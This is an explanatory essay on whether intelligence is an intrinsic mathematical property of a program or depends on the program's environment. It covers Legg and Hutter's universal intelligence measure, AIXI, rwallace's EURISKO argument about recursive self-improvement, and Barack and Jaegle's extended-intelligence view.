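# Is intelligence a mathematical property of a program, or an empirical property of a program in its environment?

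## What is being disputed

Whether intelligence belongs to a program alone, or to a program together with the world it acts in, is an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence. The dispute took its present form in an argument about EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s to discover new rules of thumb. In a comment on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, the user rwallace argued that whether a change improves a program depends on the world as well as on the program. A program that could inspect only its own code therefore could not tell an improvement from a bug.

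The dispute matters for recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could repeatedly make itself better at improving itself. If rwallace is right, such a system has to run each new version, put it to work and learn from what happens. Otherwise, a program with enough computing power could in principle improve itself without any contact with the outside world. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in the debate to loose use of the term. Everyone uses it to mean that what AI models can do affects how fast models improve, but some writers count any such feedback and others only strong feedback.

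Today's self-improving systems work by trial. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Each version is scored on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and an archive keeps earlier versions as starting points for new ones. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a lower score did not reliably show that a change was a mistake. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) concludes from systems of this kind that the test defines progress as well as measuring it, and that the agent can get no better than the test. But Sakana AI reports that its agent's gains carried over to other models and tasks. If so, the benchmark measured something broader than performance on its own tasks, and the dispute is over what it measured.

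### Keys, locks and genomes

Philosophers distinguish intrinsic properties, which a thing has whatever surrounds it, from relational properties, which it has only with respect to something else. A key's shape is intrinsic, because a locksmith can describe it precisely without mentioning any lock. Whether the key fits is relational, because changing the lock can make the key useless even though the key stays the same.

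Biology has a similar distinction between an organism's genome and its fitness (roughly, its expected number of surviving offspring). A laboratory can read the genome from a few cells, but fitness depends on where the organism lives. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant have some protection against severe malaria, which is no advantage in a country without malaria.

The distinction between mathematical and empirical properties is less firm than it looks, though. Given a complete description of a lock, we can work out from geometry whether a key fits, without trying it. We can also score each key by the share of locks of a certain make that it opens, so that a master key scores high. This score depends on someone's choice of which locks to list and how much each one counts, but it can look intrinsic to the key because, once the list is fixed, it follows from the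 key's shape. Much of the argument about machine intelligence is similarly about which environments to include and how to weight them.

### Agents and environments

For a program, the counterpart of the lock is an environment. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use the standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the program, or agent, an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. Formally, an agent is any rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't specify how either one works inside, so the agent could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

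The framework includes a reward because one cannot explain a goal in words to an arbitrary machine, any more than to a dog. Since the environment determines when rewards arrive, it also contains the goal, so this framework already places the standard of success outside the program.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased. The table gives the average winnings per round, in dollars, for fair coins and for coins that each land heads four times in five.

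| Program | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always guesses two heads | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Counts past results, then adapts | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.64 |

If the program that always guesses one head rewrites itself to always guess two, its winnings halve with fair coins and double with the biased ones. Neither version's code shows which will happen, which illustrates rwallace's point.

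The program in the last row is harder to classify because, after some losses while it learns, it does nearly as well as the better of the two fixed guessers whichever coins it is given. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to the program will call this intelligence. An opponent can reply that counting works only because a coin that favours heads today will favour heads tomorrow, which is a fact about the coins and not the program.

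### Defining, measuring and deciding

People in this debate often confuse three questions: whether anyone can define intelligence from the program alone, whether anyone can measure it, and whether an algorithm can determine which of two programs is more intelligent. A "no" to one is easy to mistake for a "no" to the others.

Legg and Hutter deliberately separate the definition of intelligence from its measurement. They define it as a weighted total of the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments. They say that nobody can compute this value, and that a practical test could only sample some of the environments. They compare this to randomness. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as, essentially, one with no regularity that could be used to compress it, while a statistician can only check for a finite list of regularities. It would be a mistake to define randomness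 as passing those checks, because someone could then build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter rank a few toy agents by argument, but concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents is more intelligent.

A quantity can have an exact definition and still be impossible to compute. Mathematicians discovered this in the 1930s. The result depends on a precise definition of computing, which Turing (1936) gave in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. It reads the symbol on one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing argued that machines this simple can carry out any calculation that a person could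 do on paper by following rules.

Turing also showed how to turn any such table into a whole number. The first machine in the paper, which prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, becomes a 47-digit number. Another machine can read such a number, and Turing designed a universal machine that, given the description of any other machine on its tape, prints whatever that machine would print. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. This is why a program can read, edit and run its own code, and why an environment that follows computable rules can be treated as another program.

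There are limits to what one program can work out about another. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that has run for a year without stopping may still stop later.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then a programmer could write a program C that takes a program's code as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If H answers "yes", C loops forever, and if H answers "no", C stops. When C is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H answered about it. H is therefore wrong about C, so no such H can exist.

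Turing's own proof concerned machines that go on printing digits forever rather than machines that stop, but it relies on the same kind of self-reference. In the same paper, Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. Such questions are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Many individual cases are easy, such as whether a program stops when its only instruction is to stop.

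Given an ordered list of all programs, we can define a number whose first binary digit after the point is 1 if the first program eventually stops when run without input and 0 if it does not, whose second digit does the same for the second program, and so on. This definition fixes every digit, but no algorithm can print all the digits one after another, because it would solve the halting problem. Turing defined a closely related number and wrote that, as far as was then known, it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, but not by a uniform process. After enough digits, "an essentially new method is necessary".

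The same material yields a toy measure of merit. Give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and 0 if it never does. The score depends on the program alone, which settles the question of definition. Watching a program stop proves that its score is 1, but no amount of waiting can prove that a score is 0. Nor can any algorithm decide in every case which of two programs scores higher. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program stops by comparing that program with one that loops forever.

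The lack of an algorithm for comparing two programs on some property does not make that property relational. Some relational properties are easy to decide. For example, whether a program passes fifty fixed tests within an hour depends on the tests as much as on the program, and anyone can find out by running the program for an hour.

A program that tries to judge its own modifications by inspecting its code therefore faces two different obstacles. The first is undecidability, which Rice's theorem extends from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. The second, raised by rwallace, is that the code does not contain the relevant facts. A device that correctly answered every question about what programs compute would remove the first obstacle, but it would still contain no information about whether the coins on the table are biased.

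### Complexity

Any score that adds up results over many environments has to give each one a weight, and Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of 0s and 1s, p is a program, and U is the universal machine that runs it. A string of a trillion 0s has a low K, because a very short program can loop a trillion times and print a 0 each time. A long string from repeated coin tosses almost always has a high K, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

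A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so the definition has to name a reference machine. Switching to another universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every string. That number is the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. One thing the parties dispute is whether it is small enough to ignore.

K is another quantity with an exact definition that no algorithm can compute. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order until it found one whose K exceeded a million bits, and print that string. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding any program that prints a string puts an upper limit on the string's K, but there may always be a shorter program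 that nobody has found.

### The three positions

Legg and Hutter formalised the view that intelligence is a mathematical property of the program, a single number that is settled once someone chooses a reference machine. rwallace's objection rests on the view that intelligence belongs to the program and its environment together, so that only contact with the environment can show whether a change was an improvement. Another participant in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* put a third view to rwallace, that intelligence is relative to a regular world. On this view, the environments that programs actually run in are such a small and orderly part of all possible ones that success on a few tasks is good evidence of success on most others.

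## The view that intelligence is a mathematical property of the program

Legg and Hutter base their measure on what psychologists have written about human intelligence, starting with ten expert definitions. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about adapting oneself to circumstances, and David Wechsler, whose tests psychologists still use, wrote about dealing effectively with the environment. In Legg and Hutter's reading, all ten definitions describe an individual interacting with something outside it. The definitions also mention success, which implies a goal, though they don't specify the goal. They emphasize learning and new situations, which implies that the individual cannot fully know its surroundings in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter sum this up by defining intelligence as how well an agent can reach its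 goals across many different environments.

Legg and Hutter leave reasoning, planning and memory out of this definition because they treat them as means to success, and other kinds of machine might succeed by other means. They also avoid IQ, because an IQ score places a person relative to a population, so a machine's score would change whenever someone built better machines. A collection of narrow tricks can also pass an IQ test. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that simple programs Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take such tests scored about as well as people.

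### The formula

The informal definition mentions environments, so it sounds like the description of a relational property. But the formula that Legg and Hutter derive from it gives each agent a single number:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ over an unlimited future. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter call Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) the agent's universal intelligence.

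Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because many of these have no finite description, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. This restriction still allows environments that behave randomly, since a program can specify the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. They also point out that nobody has found a physical law that a computer could not simulate in this sense.

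The cap on total reward addresses the problem of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose that rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted one definition rather than a family of them. So they only require that the rewards in each environment add up to no more than 1, which makes the weighting of early and late success part of the environment.

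### A toy case

Suppose that only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and that two agents, A and B, earned the rewards shown here.

| Shortest program | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's reward × weight | B's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.2500 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2250 | 0.1500 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0563 |
| 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.0141 |
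| Total | | | | 0.239 | 0.220 |

A ranks higher, although B earns more reward in two of the three environments and has twice A's average reward. The 2-bit environment carries four times the weight of the 4-bit one and sixteen times that of the 6-bit one, so A's lead of 0.3 there outweighs B's larger leads in the other two. B would overtake A if its reward in the 2-bit environment rose from 0.6 to just above 0.675.

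V depends on both the agent and the environment. Summing it over all environments gives a score that no longer varies with the environment, just as the share of locks a key opens isn't specific to any one lock.

Suppose A rewrites itself as B while running in the 4-bit environment. Its expected reward there rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but its universal intelligence falls from 0.239 to 0.220. By Legg and Hutter's definition it has become less intelligent, even though it is now much better at its current task. A defender of Υ can therefore accept everything rwallace said about rewards. Whether the change raises the program's expected reward depends on the environment, but it lowers Υ by the same amount whichever environment the program is running in.

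Υ is strictly a property of the program's behaviour, so two programs that always respond alike have the same score, however different their code is. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests of this kind by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent succeeds, so long as it does so across a huge range of environments. They also don't count how much computation an agent uses. In their model the environment waits for the agent's next action, so a rewrite that made a program a thousand times faster without changing its choices would not raise its Υ. Anyone who uses Υ to judge self-improvement has to accept this strange result, even though engineers would call such a speed-up a large improvement.

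### Why simple environments count for more

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but people still call 10 the intelligent one, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

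Legg and Hutter say "on average" because a sensible choice can turn out badly. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter add up results over many environments so that a single case like this doesn't make the dim player count as more intelligent.

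The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment can have intricate rules and still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor concerns explanations of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

An opponent can object that this assumes its conclusion. Preferring simple explanations raises an agent's score because the measure gives simple environments most of the weight. This doesn't show whether the preference helps elsewhere. Legg and Hutter do allow for other weightings. Their shorter survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), mentions that one could condition the complexity measure on knowledge of the world. An environment would then count as simple if a short program could describe it using that knowledge.

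To check the formula, Legg and Hutter consider a few agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that acts at random should score low, because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low, because it can only play one complex game. A basic learner, which records what reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one, should score higher than both. A learner that also remembers the previous step scores higher still, because it can succeed where, for instance, the reward comes from alternating between two actions.

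Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show the value of planning. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in every round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns more than five times as much as two rounds of rest. An agent that looks one step ahead stays at the bottom, except when it occasionally climbs at random, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. The formula ranks all these agents in the expected order, though the arguments are informal and depend on what happens in most environments. Legg and Hutter decline to rank humans, but they suspect that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

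### AIXI

The formula also determines what the best possible agent would do. At each step, the agent would consider every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits everything the agent has seen. It would then take the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. In the coin game, it would give some weight to fair coins, biased coins and coins that follow a pattern, and would change its guesses as the results came in. Hutter had already defined this agent and named it AIXI.

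No program can carry out these steps, because the weights depend on K. Even if someone supplied the weights, working out the expected rewards accurately would take far too much computation to be practical.

AIXI's top score is weak evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Hutter's theorems about AIXI's behaviour are better evidence. The main one is that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in every environment where a general agent can achieve this. The condition is needed because in some environments a reasonable early mistake permanently limits the reward an agent can get. In the banknote example, AIXI would presumably say yes in the thirteenth round as well.

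### A test that runs on a computer

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test avoids computing K by sampling programs at random. It draws random bits until they form a complete program, so each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it. Short programs therefore turn up more often, and a plain average of the agent's scores can replace the weighted sum.

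Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, as the reference machine, and added a command that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes out a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation. Because of the halting problem, they discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

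They compared six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward from each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI.

Every agent except MC-AIXI, which took a lot of computation to run, faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents' scores rose in the order of the list, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs, all the scores were lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. So the most sophisticated agent's rank depended on the length of the test, the kind of outside choice that Legg and Hutter had tried to remove from the definition by capping rewards.

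The scores also depended on how much computation an agent did. MC-AIXI scored higher the more possible futures it simulated before each action, but letting it build larger models of its environment seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size. Small changes to the set-up, such as more symbols on the tape, did not change the overall pattern. However, Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine. They add that an experiment cannot confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, only that it behaves as expected. Here, that meant giving higher scores to the agents they already thought more intelligent.

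Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, whose work Legg and Veness discuss, gave a related test to people. The test's environments had only three, six or nine randomly connected states, and people did no better than simple Q-learning. This fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion about human scores, but Legg and Veness think the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

To compare two versions of an agent, Legg and Veness run both on the same sample of environment programs, so that neither gets an easier set. They recommend this for designers deciding whether to accept a new version. A program with enough computing power could do the same with its own successors. It would have to run them as well as inspect their code, but it could generate all the environments itself, without any contact with the outside world. If Υ is the right measure, rwallace is right that a program has to try out its changes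 but wrong that it has to do so in the outside world.

### Smith's problem generators

*Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (Smith, 2006) gives a similar definition, which Smith reached before learning of Hutter's work. In it, a test consists of two programs. A problem generator produces an endless series of problems, with some hidden data about each, and a solution checker uses the hidden data to score the answers. For example, a generator could scramble a Rubik's cube, and the checker could give more points for shorter solutions. Nobody tells the program under test what the problems mean, so it must work this out from the scores. The generator and the checker must both run quickly, which limits the tests to problems whose answers a computer can check quickly.

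On this definition, one program is more intelligent than another if in the long run it scores at least as high on every test and higher on some. The definition would not rank A and B from the toy case, because each scores higher than the other on some test. But Smith proved that some programs, given enough time, score at least as high on any test as any other program that runs reasonably fast, and need at most a constant factor more computing time. This result is a reply to the objection that the definition leaves most programs unranked, which would make intelligence many quantities rather than one.

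Smith's proof describes how to build one. The program goes through possible competitors one by one and calculates how each would have scored on the problems so far. It answers new problems with the best competitor it has found, and spends half its time looking for a better one. But the time needed to find a competitor doubles with every bit of its code, so a competitor only 100 bits long could take around 10^30 attempts. Smith also argues that, if certain ciphers are as hard to break as cryptographers believe, no method can avoid this exponential growth in search time in the worst case, because finding a secret key amounts to finding an unknown short program.

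The theorem supports the idea that general ability can belong to a program, since one short program eventually matches every specialist at its own speciality. It is much less useful for ranking programs that anyone could use, because any two programs of Smith's kind count as equal, even if one would need longer than the age of the universe to catch up with the other. The construction also depends on feedback, because the program can identify the better competitor only from problems the test has already scored.

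Smith disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether efficiency is part of intelligence. Smith thinks it is, and dismisses Block's lookup table because the table would not fit in the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems than Smith's limits allow, those agents would surely be more intelligent. They also complain that Smith's definition is incomplete because it leaves researchers to think up the tests.

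### Alexander's election

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) defines when one agent is more intelligent than another, without assigning either a number. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. The difficulty is deciding which agent wins when there are infinitely many votes.

Letting one environment decide would not work. For any agent and any one environment without randomness, there is another agent that earns exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions from memory and ignoring everything it observes. But Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, shows that with finitely many voters any rule that meets two reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters other rules become possible. Such a rule specifies which sets of environments count as winning blocs:

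- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc, but not both.
- A winning bloc still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

Mathematicians call such a collection an ultrafilter. The last condition keeps the ranking consistent. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, so A ranks above C.

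Alexander uses these rules to prove general facts about intelligence. For example, a team of two agents might act as one member if its first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones always makes such a team more intelligent. This need not hold if intelligence depends on the size of the wins, and Alexander leaves open whether it holds for Υ.

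Alexander's main objection to Υ is that simple environments dominate it. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest almost completely determine an agent's score. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because 100 bits is roughly 30 BF symbols, and Legg and Veness found many environments of that length incomprehensible when they looked at the code. In Alexander's own method, if no single environment decides the ranking, then no finite set of environments can decide it either, so the results of any finite number of tests have no effect on the ranking. With Υ, a long enough finite list of simple environments determines the score to any desired accuracy.

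It is also hard to call Alexander's ranking a property of the programs, because different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander sees the freedom to choose an ultrafilter as an advantage, because it covers decisions that anyone defining intelligence has to make. For instance, if environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops playing once it has earned a certain amount might count as more or less intelligent than one that plays on, depending on how much one dislikes risk.

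### Judging the definitions

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six kinds of definition using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. By these criteria, a good definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning of the word, use exact terms, be fruitful for science and be simple. Carnap held that such a definition can be more or less satisfactory, but never right or wrong. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that was more useful.

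Chen classifies Legg and Hutter's definition under "Agent-Environment Relationship", which would put them on rwallace's side of the dispute. The classification fits their informal definition but not their formula. Chen finds the definition simple but too broad, because bacteria and tardigrades also adapt to their surroundings. Chen also argues that it gives too much weight to present reactions and too little to planning, and that nobody could test an agent in every environment.

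Υ counts all future reward and ranks the agent that climbs the slide above the one that rests, so the complaint about planning does not apply to it. The formula assigns a score rather than sorting things into intelligent and unintelligent, so a bacterium could get a very low score. The complaint about testing concerns how to measure intelligence, which Legg and Hutter separate from how to define it.

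Expert opinion may favour Smith on computing costs. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which experts judged nine definitions of intelligence. Pei Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing. It describes intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and argued that limits on resources do not belong in a definition of intelligence.

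One of Chen's thought experiments favours the view that intelligence belongs to the agent. A person who climbs into a robot with superhuman strength and precision can solve many more problems, but Chen thinks the person is no more intelligent than before. But Chen's final proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Both abilities depend on the environment, since a program's predictions can be accurate in one environment and useless in another. Under this hypothesis, a program therefore has no score of its own until someone chooses the environments.

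## The view that intelligence belongs to program and environment together

If a program has no score until someone chooses the environments, then reading its code cannot show whether a change made it better. This is the core of rwallace's argument in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, which runs as follows:

1. Whether a change improves a program depends on the world as well as on the program.
2. A program that inspects only itself has access only to facts about the program.
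3. So it cannot tell whether a change to itself is an improvement or a bug.

This view opposes the idea that a program can improve itself in isolation. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a simulation of such recursive self-improvement. Mahoney ruled out evolution, in which agents change at random and an external test selects among them, and any outside information on how to improve. rwallace thought this hopeless, because even human programmers cannot recognise improvements by "pure armchair thought". Another participant answered that nobody expects an AI to improve itself without learning from its surroundings.

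rwallace also linked to a longer essay, *RecursiveSelfImprovement*, which gave three objections and called each of them fatal even in principle. One was the argument above. Another was that a program would have to be at least as smart as its programmers to improve on their work, so self-improvement could not matter until people had reached human-level AI by other means. The third was that any system that modifies itself relies on a lower layer that stays fixed. Only the argument about the world concerns what intelligence is.

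### What a program can learn from its own code

rwallace's example is the requirement that a program have an intuitive user interface. Nobody can specify formally what makes an interface intuitive, and a program could not find out by inspecting itself, because the answer depends on people, who are not part of the code. For instance, an arrow pointing right usually means "next" to someone who reads English, but software in Arabic usually reverses it. A change that flips the arrows is a bug for one group of users and an improvement for the other, though the new code is the same for both.

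An indexing algorithm, which organises data so that a program can find items quickly, is different because a programmer can state formally what it has to do. A program could then look for faster versions of its own indexing algorithm and accept only those that it can prove meet the specification. rwallace thought this approach promising and was working on it. So the argument is compatible with some self-improvement by inspection, as long as the code contains the standard of success.

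EURISKO's best-known success was at a wargame called Traveller. rwallace pointed out that a set of rules fully captured the game and that EURISKO contained those rules. The program could therefore judge a strategy without contact with the outside world. rwallace counted this as machine learning, not self-improvement, and thought Lenat could easily have made EURISKO's changes to itself by hand. To count as self-improvement for rwallace, a system would have to develop a substantial body of code that was useful outside games. Sakana AI's coding agent has arguably done so since, but it needed to run each version on repair tasks from real software, as the first premise predicts.

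The second premise is the weaker one, because code can contain facts about the world. Suppose a program for the coin game stores a record that each coin lands heads four times in five. It can calculate that always guessing two heads scores better than always guessing one, and rewrite itself accordingly without another toss. A language model trained on human writing contains much information about people, which could help it judge an interface. rwallace allowed that a future science might produce a formal specification of human psychology. If a program could contain one, the obstacle to self-improvement by inspection is missing information, and it is no longer clear why such self-improvement is impossible in principle.

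But inspecting the code cannot show whether the information stored in it is still true. If someone swaps the biased coins for fair ones, the stored record stays the same and the program calculates the wrong answer.

rwallace had a further argument against testing new versions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. This works for many purposes, but the main ability that version N+1 of a self-improving program needs is the ability to create version N+2. To test that, one would have to test version N+2, whose main ability is to create version N+3, and so on without end. The other participant proposed testing each version on ordinary programming tasks instead, which helps only if success on those tasks predicts success at self-improvement.

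### Extended intelligence

rwallace needs only the claim that a program's performance depends on the world. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, defend the stronger claim that intelligence is not a property of the program at all. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a potential, like the fragility of a glass that has never broken. Someone who is good at maths has the potential to solve problems they have never seen. Barack and Jaegle argue that this potential belongs to a system made up of an agent and its context, which can include its surroundings, other agents, tools and language.

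Their simplest illustration is a battery connected by a wire to a bulb socket. A bulb screwed into the socket lights up, so the whole system has a disposition to light bulbs. No single part has this disposition, since a battery alone only supplies current and a wire alone only carries it, and neither does any pair of the three parts.

Barack and Jaegle then adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers to describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wanders through Manhattan without any aids and eventually reaches his museum, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto keeps directions in a notebook and gets there much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and cannot find his car. The men have the same impairment, so the differences in their navigation come from the notebook and the grid.

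To work out what has the disposition, Barack and Jaegle use the idea of a "fink" from the philosophy of dispositions. A fink stops a disposition from showing itself just when it should, such as a device that short-circuits a wire whenever someone connects the wire to a battery. They argue that nothing can be its own fink, because a thing whose own nature always prevents it from responding under the right conditions never had the disposition. When a proposed system fails in this way, either the disposition doesn't exist or it belongs to a different system. They argue that agents alone generally fail because they cannot perform tasks unless parts of their context are present, and conclude that an intelligent system is always an agent in a context.

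### Does dependence on context settle what is intelligent?

Barack and Jaegle raise the main difficulty themselves. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but this doesn't make the carbon dioxide part of the plant. Similarly, a program might need a street grid to behave intelligently without the grid being part of what is intelligent.

Barack and Jaegle respond by adding the condition that a feature of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if it is specific to some types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis or do maths, so oxygen isn't part of the system. The street grid helps him only to navigate, so it is part of the system. This condition would also exclude the agent, which is present in every task. Barack and Jaegle reply that they are asking which parts of an agent's context to include, so the agent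 is already given. They don't claim that their two conditions are necessary or sufficient, only that they handle a range of central cases.

The added condition does not even resolve the plant example. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen but not to bend towards the light, so carbon dioxide is specific to one of its activities, just as the grid is specific to navigation. The condition would therefore make carbon dioxide part of the system that produces oxygen, which is the conclusion that made the example awkward.

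Barack and Jaegle mention a similar problem in a footnote. A glass packed in fluff doesn't break when struck, because the fluff protects it, but it is fragile with or without the packing. Wotto may be like the glass. Even while he is in the woods, it is true that he would find his way around Manhattan as Otto does if someone moved him there. Barack and Jaegle say that Otto passes their test because he would navigate if placed in Manhattan. The same reason seems to apply to Wotto, so it is unclear why he does not pass.

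We also treat strength as a property of a person, although how much someone can lift depends on what they are standing on and how easy the object is to grip. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence with strength and argues that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. The post adds that insisting the boxer Mike Tyson is objectively stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger would take the concept too far. On this account, the word is useful as long as people who are good at one feat of strength tend to be good at others, even if there is sometimes no definite answer to which of two people is stronger.

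So dependence on context doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks intelligence. The argument's remaining point is that people don't agree on the conditions in which an agent must succeed to count as intelligent, whereas they roughly agree on which knocks a glass must survive to count as sturdy. Barack and Jaegle say that "A is intelligent" is shorthand for "A in context X is intelligent". One can accept this without making the context part of what is intelligent, just as "fragile" can be shorthand for "breaks under ordinary knocks". The weaker point about conditions is enough to support rwallace's first premise, because a program that tests whether it has improved still needs a specification of which conditions count.

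### Comparing agents across contexts

Barack and Jaegle also conclude that nobody can compare the intelligence of agents in general. They imagine Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George's tools are far better than Fred's, and he would do better on a modern aptitude test, but he would be lost in Fred's world. Imagining both of them growing up in George's world may not make the comparison fairer. Fred's success depended partly on being born into a family whose members could become apprentices, and on submitting to authority for years. Some of the traits that helped him might be useless in a factory, or even harmful.

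This is a smaller problem for self-improvement. Barack and Jaegle accept comparisons that hold the context and the task fixed, and engineers can usually run two versions of a program in the same environment. Few engineers need to know which version is better in every environment, which such a comparison will not show.

They also accept that Legg and Hutter's formula measures something, but they regard doing well on Υ as one particular task, not as intelligence in general. For the same reason, they hold that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. One objection is that someone might build a system that beats the smartest people at everything people currently do. They reply that the technology needed to build it would also change the context in which people work, so comparing it with today's people is unfair. But people and such a system could still attempt the same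 tasks on the same day with the same tools, and the reply is no reason to think that the people would win.

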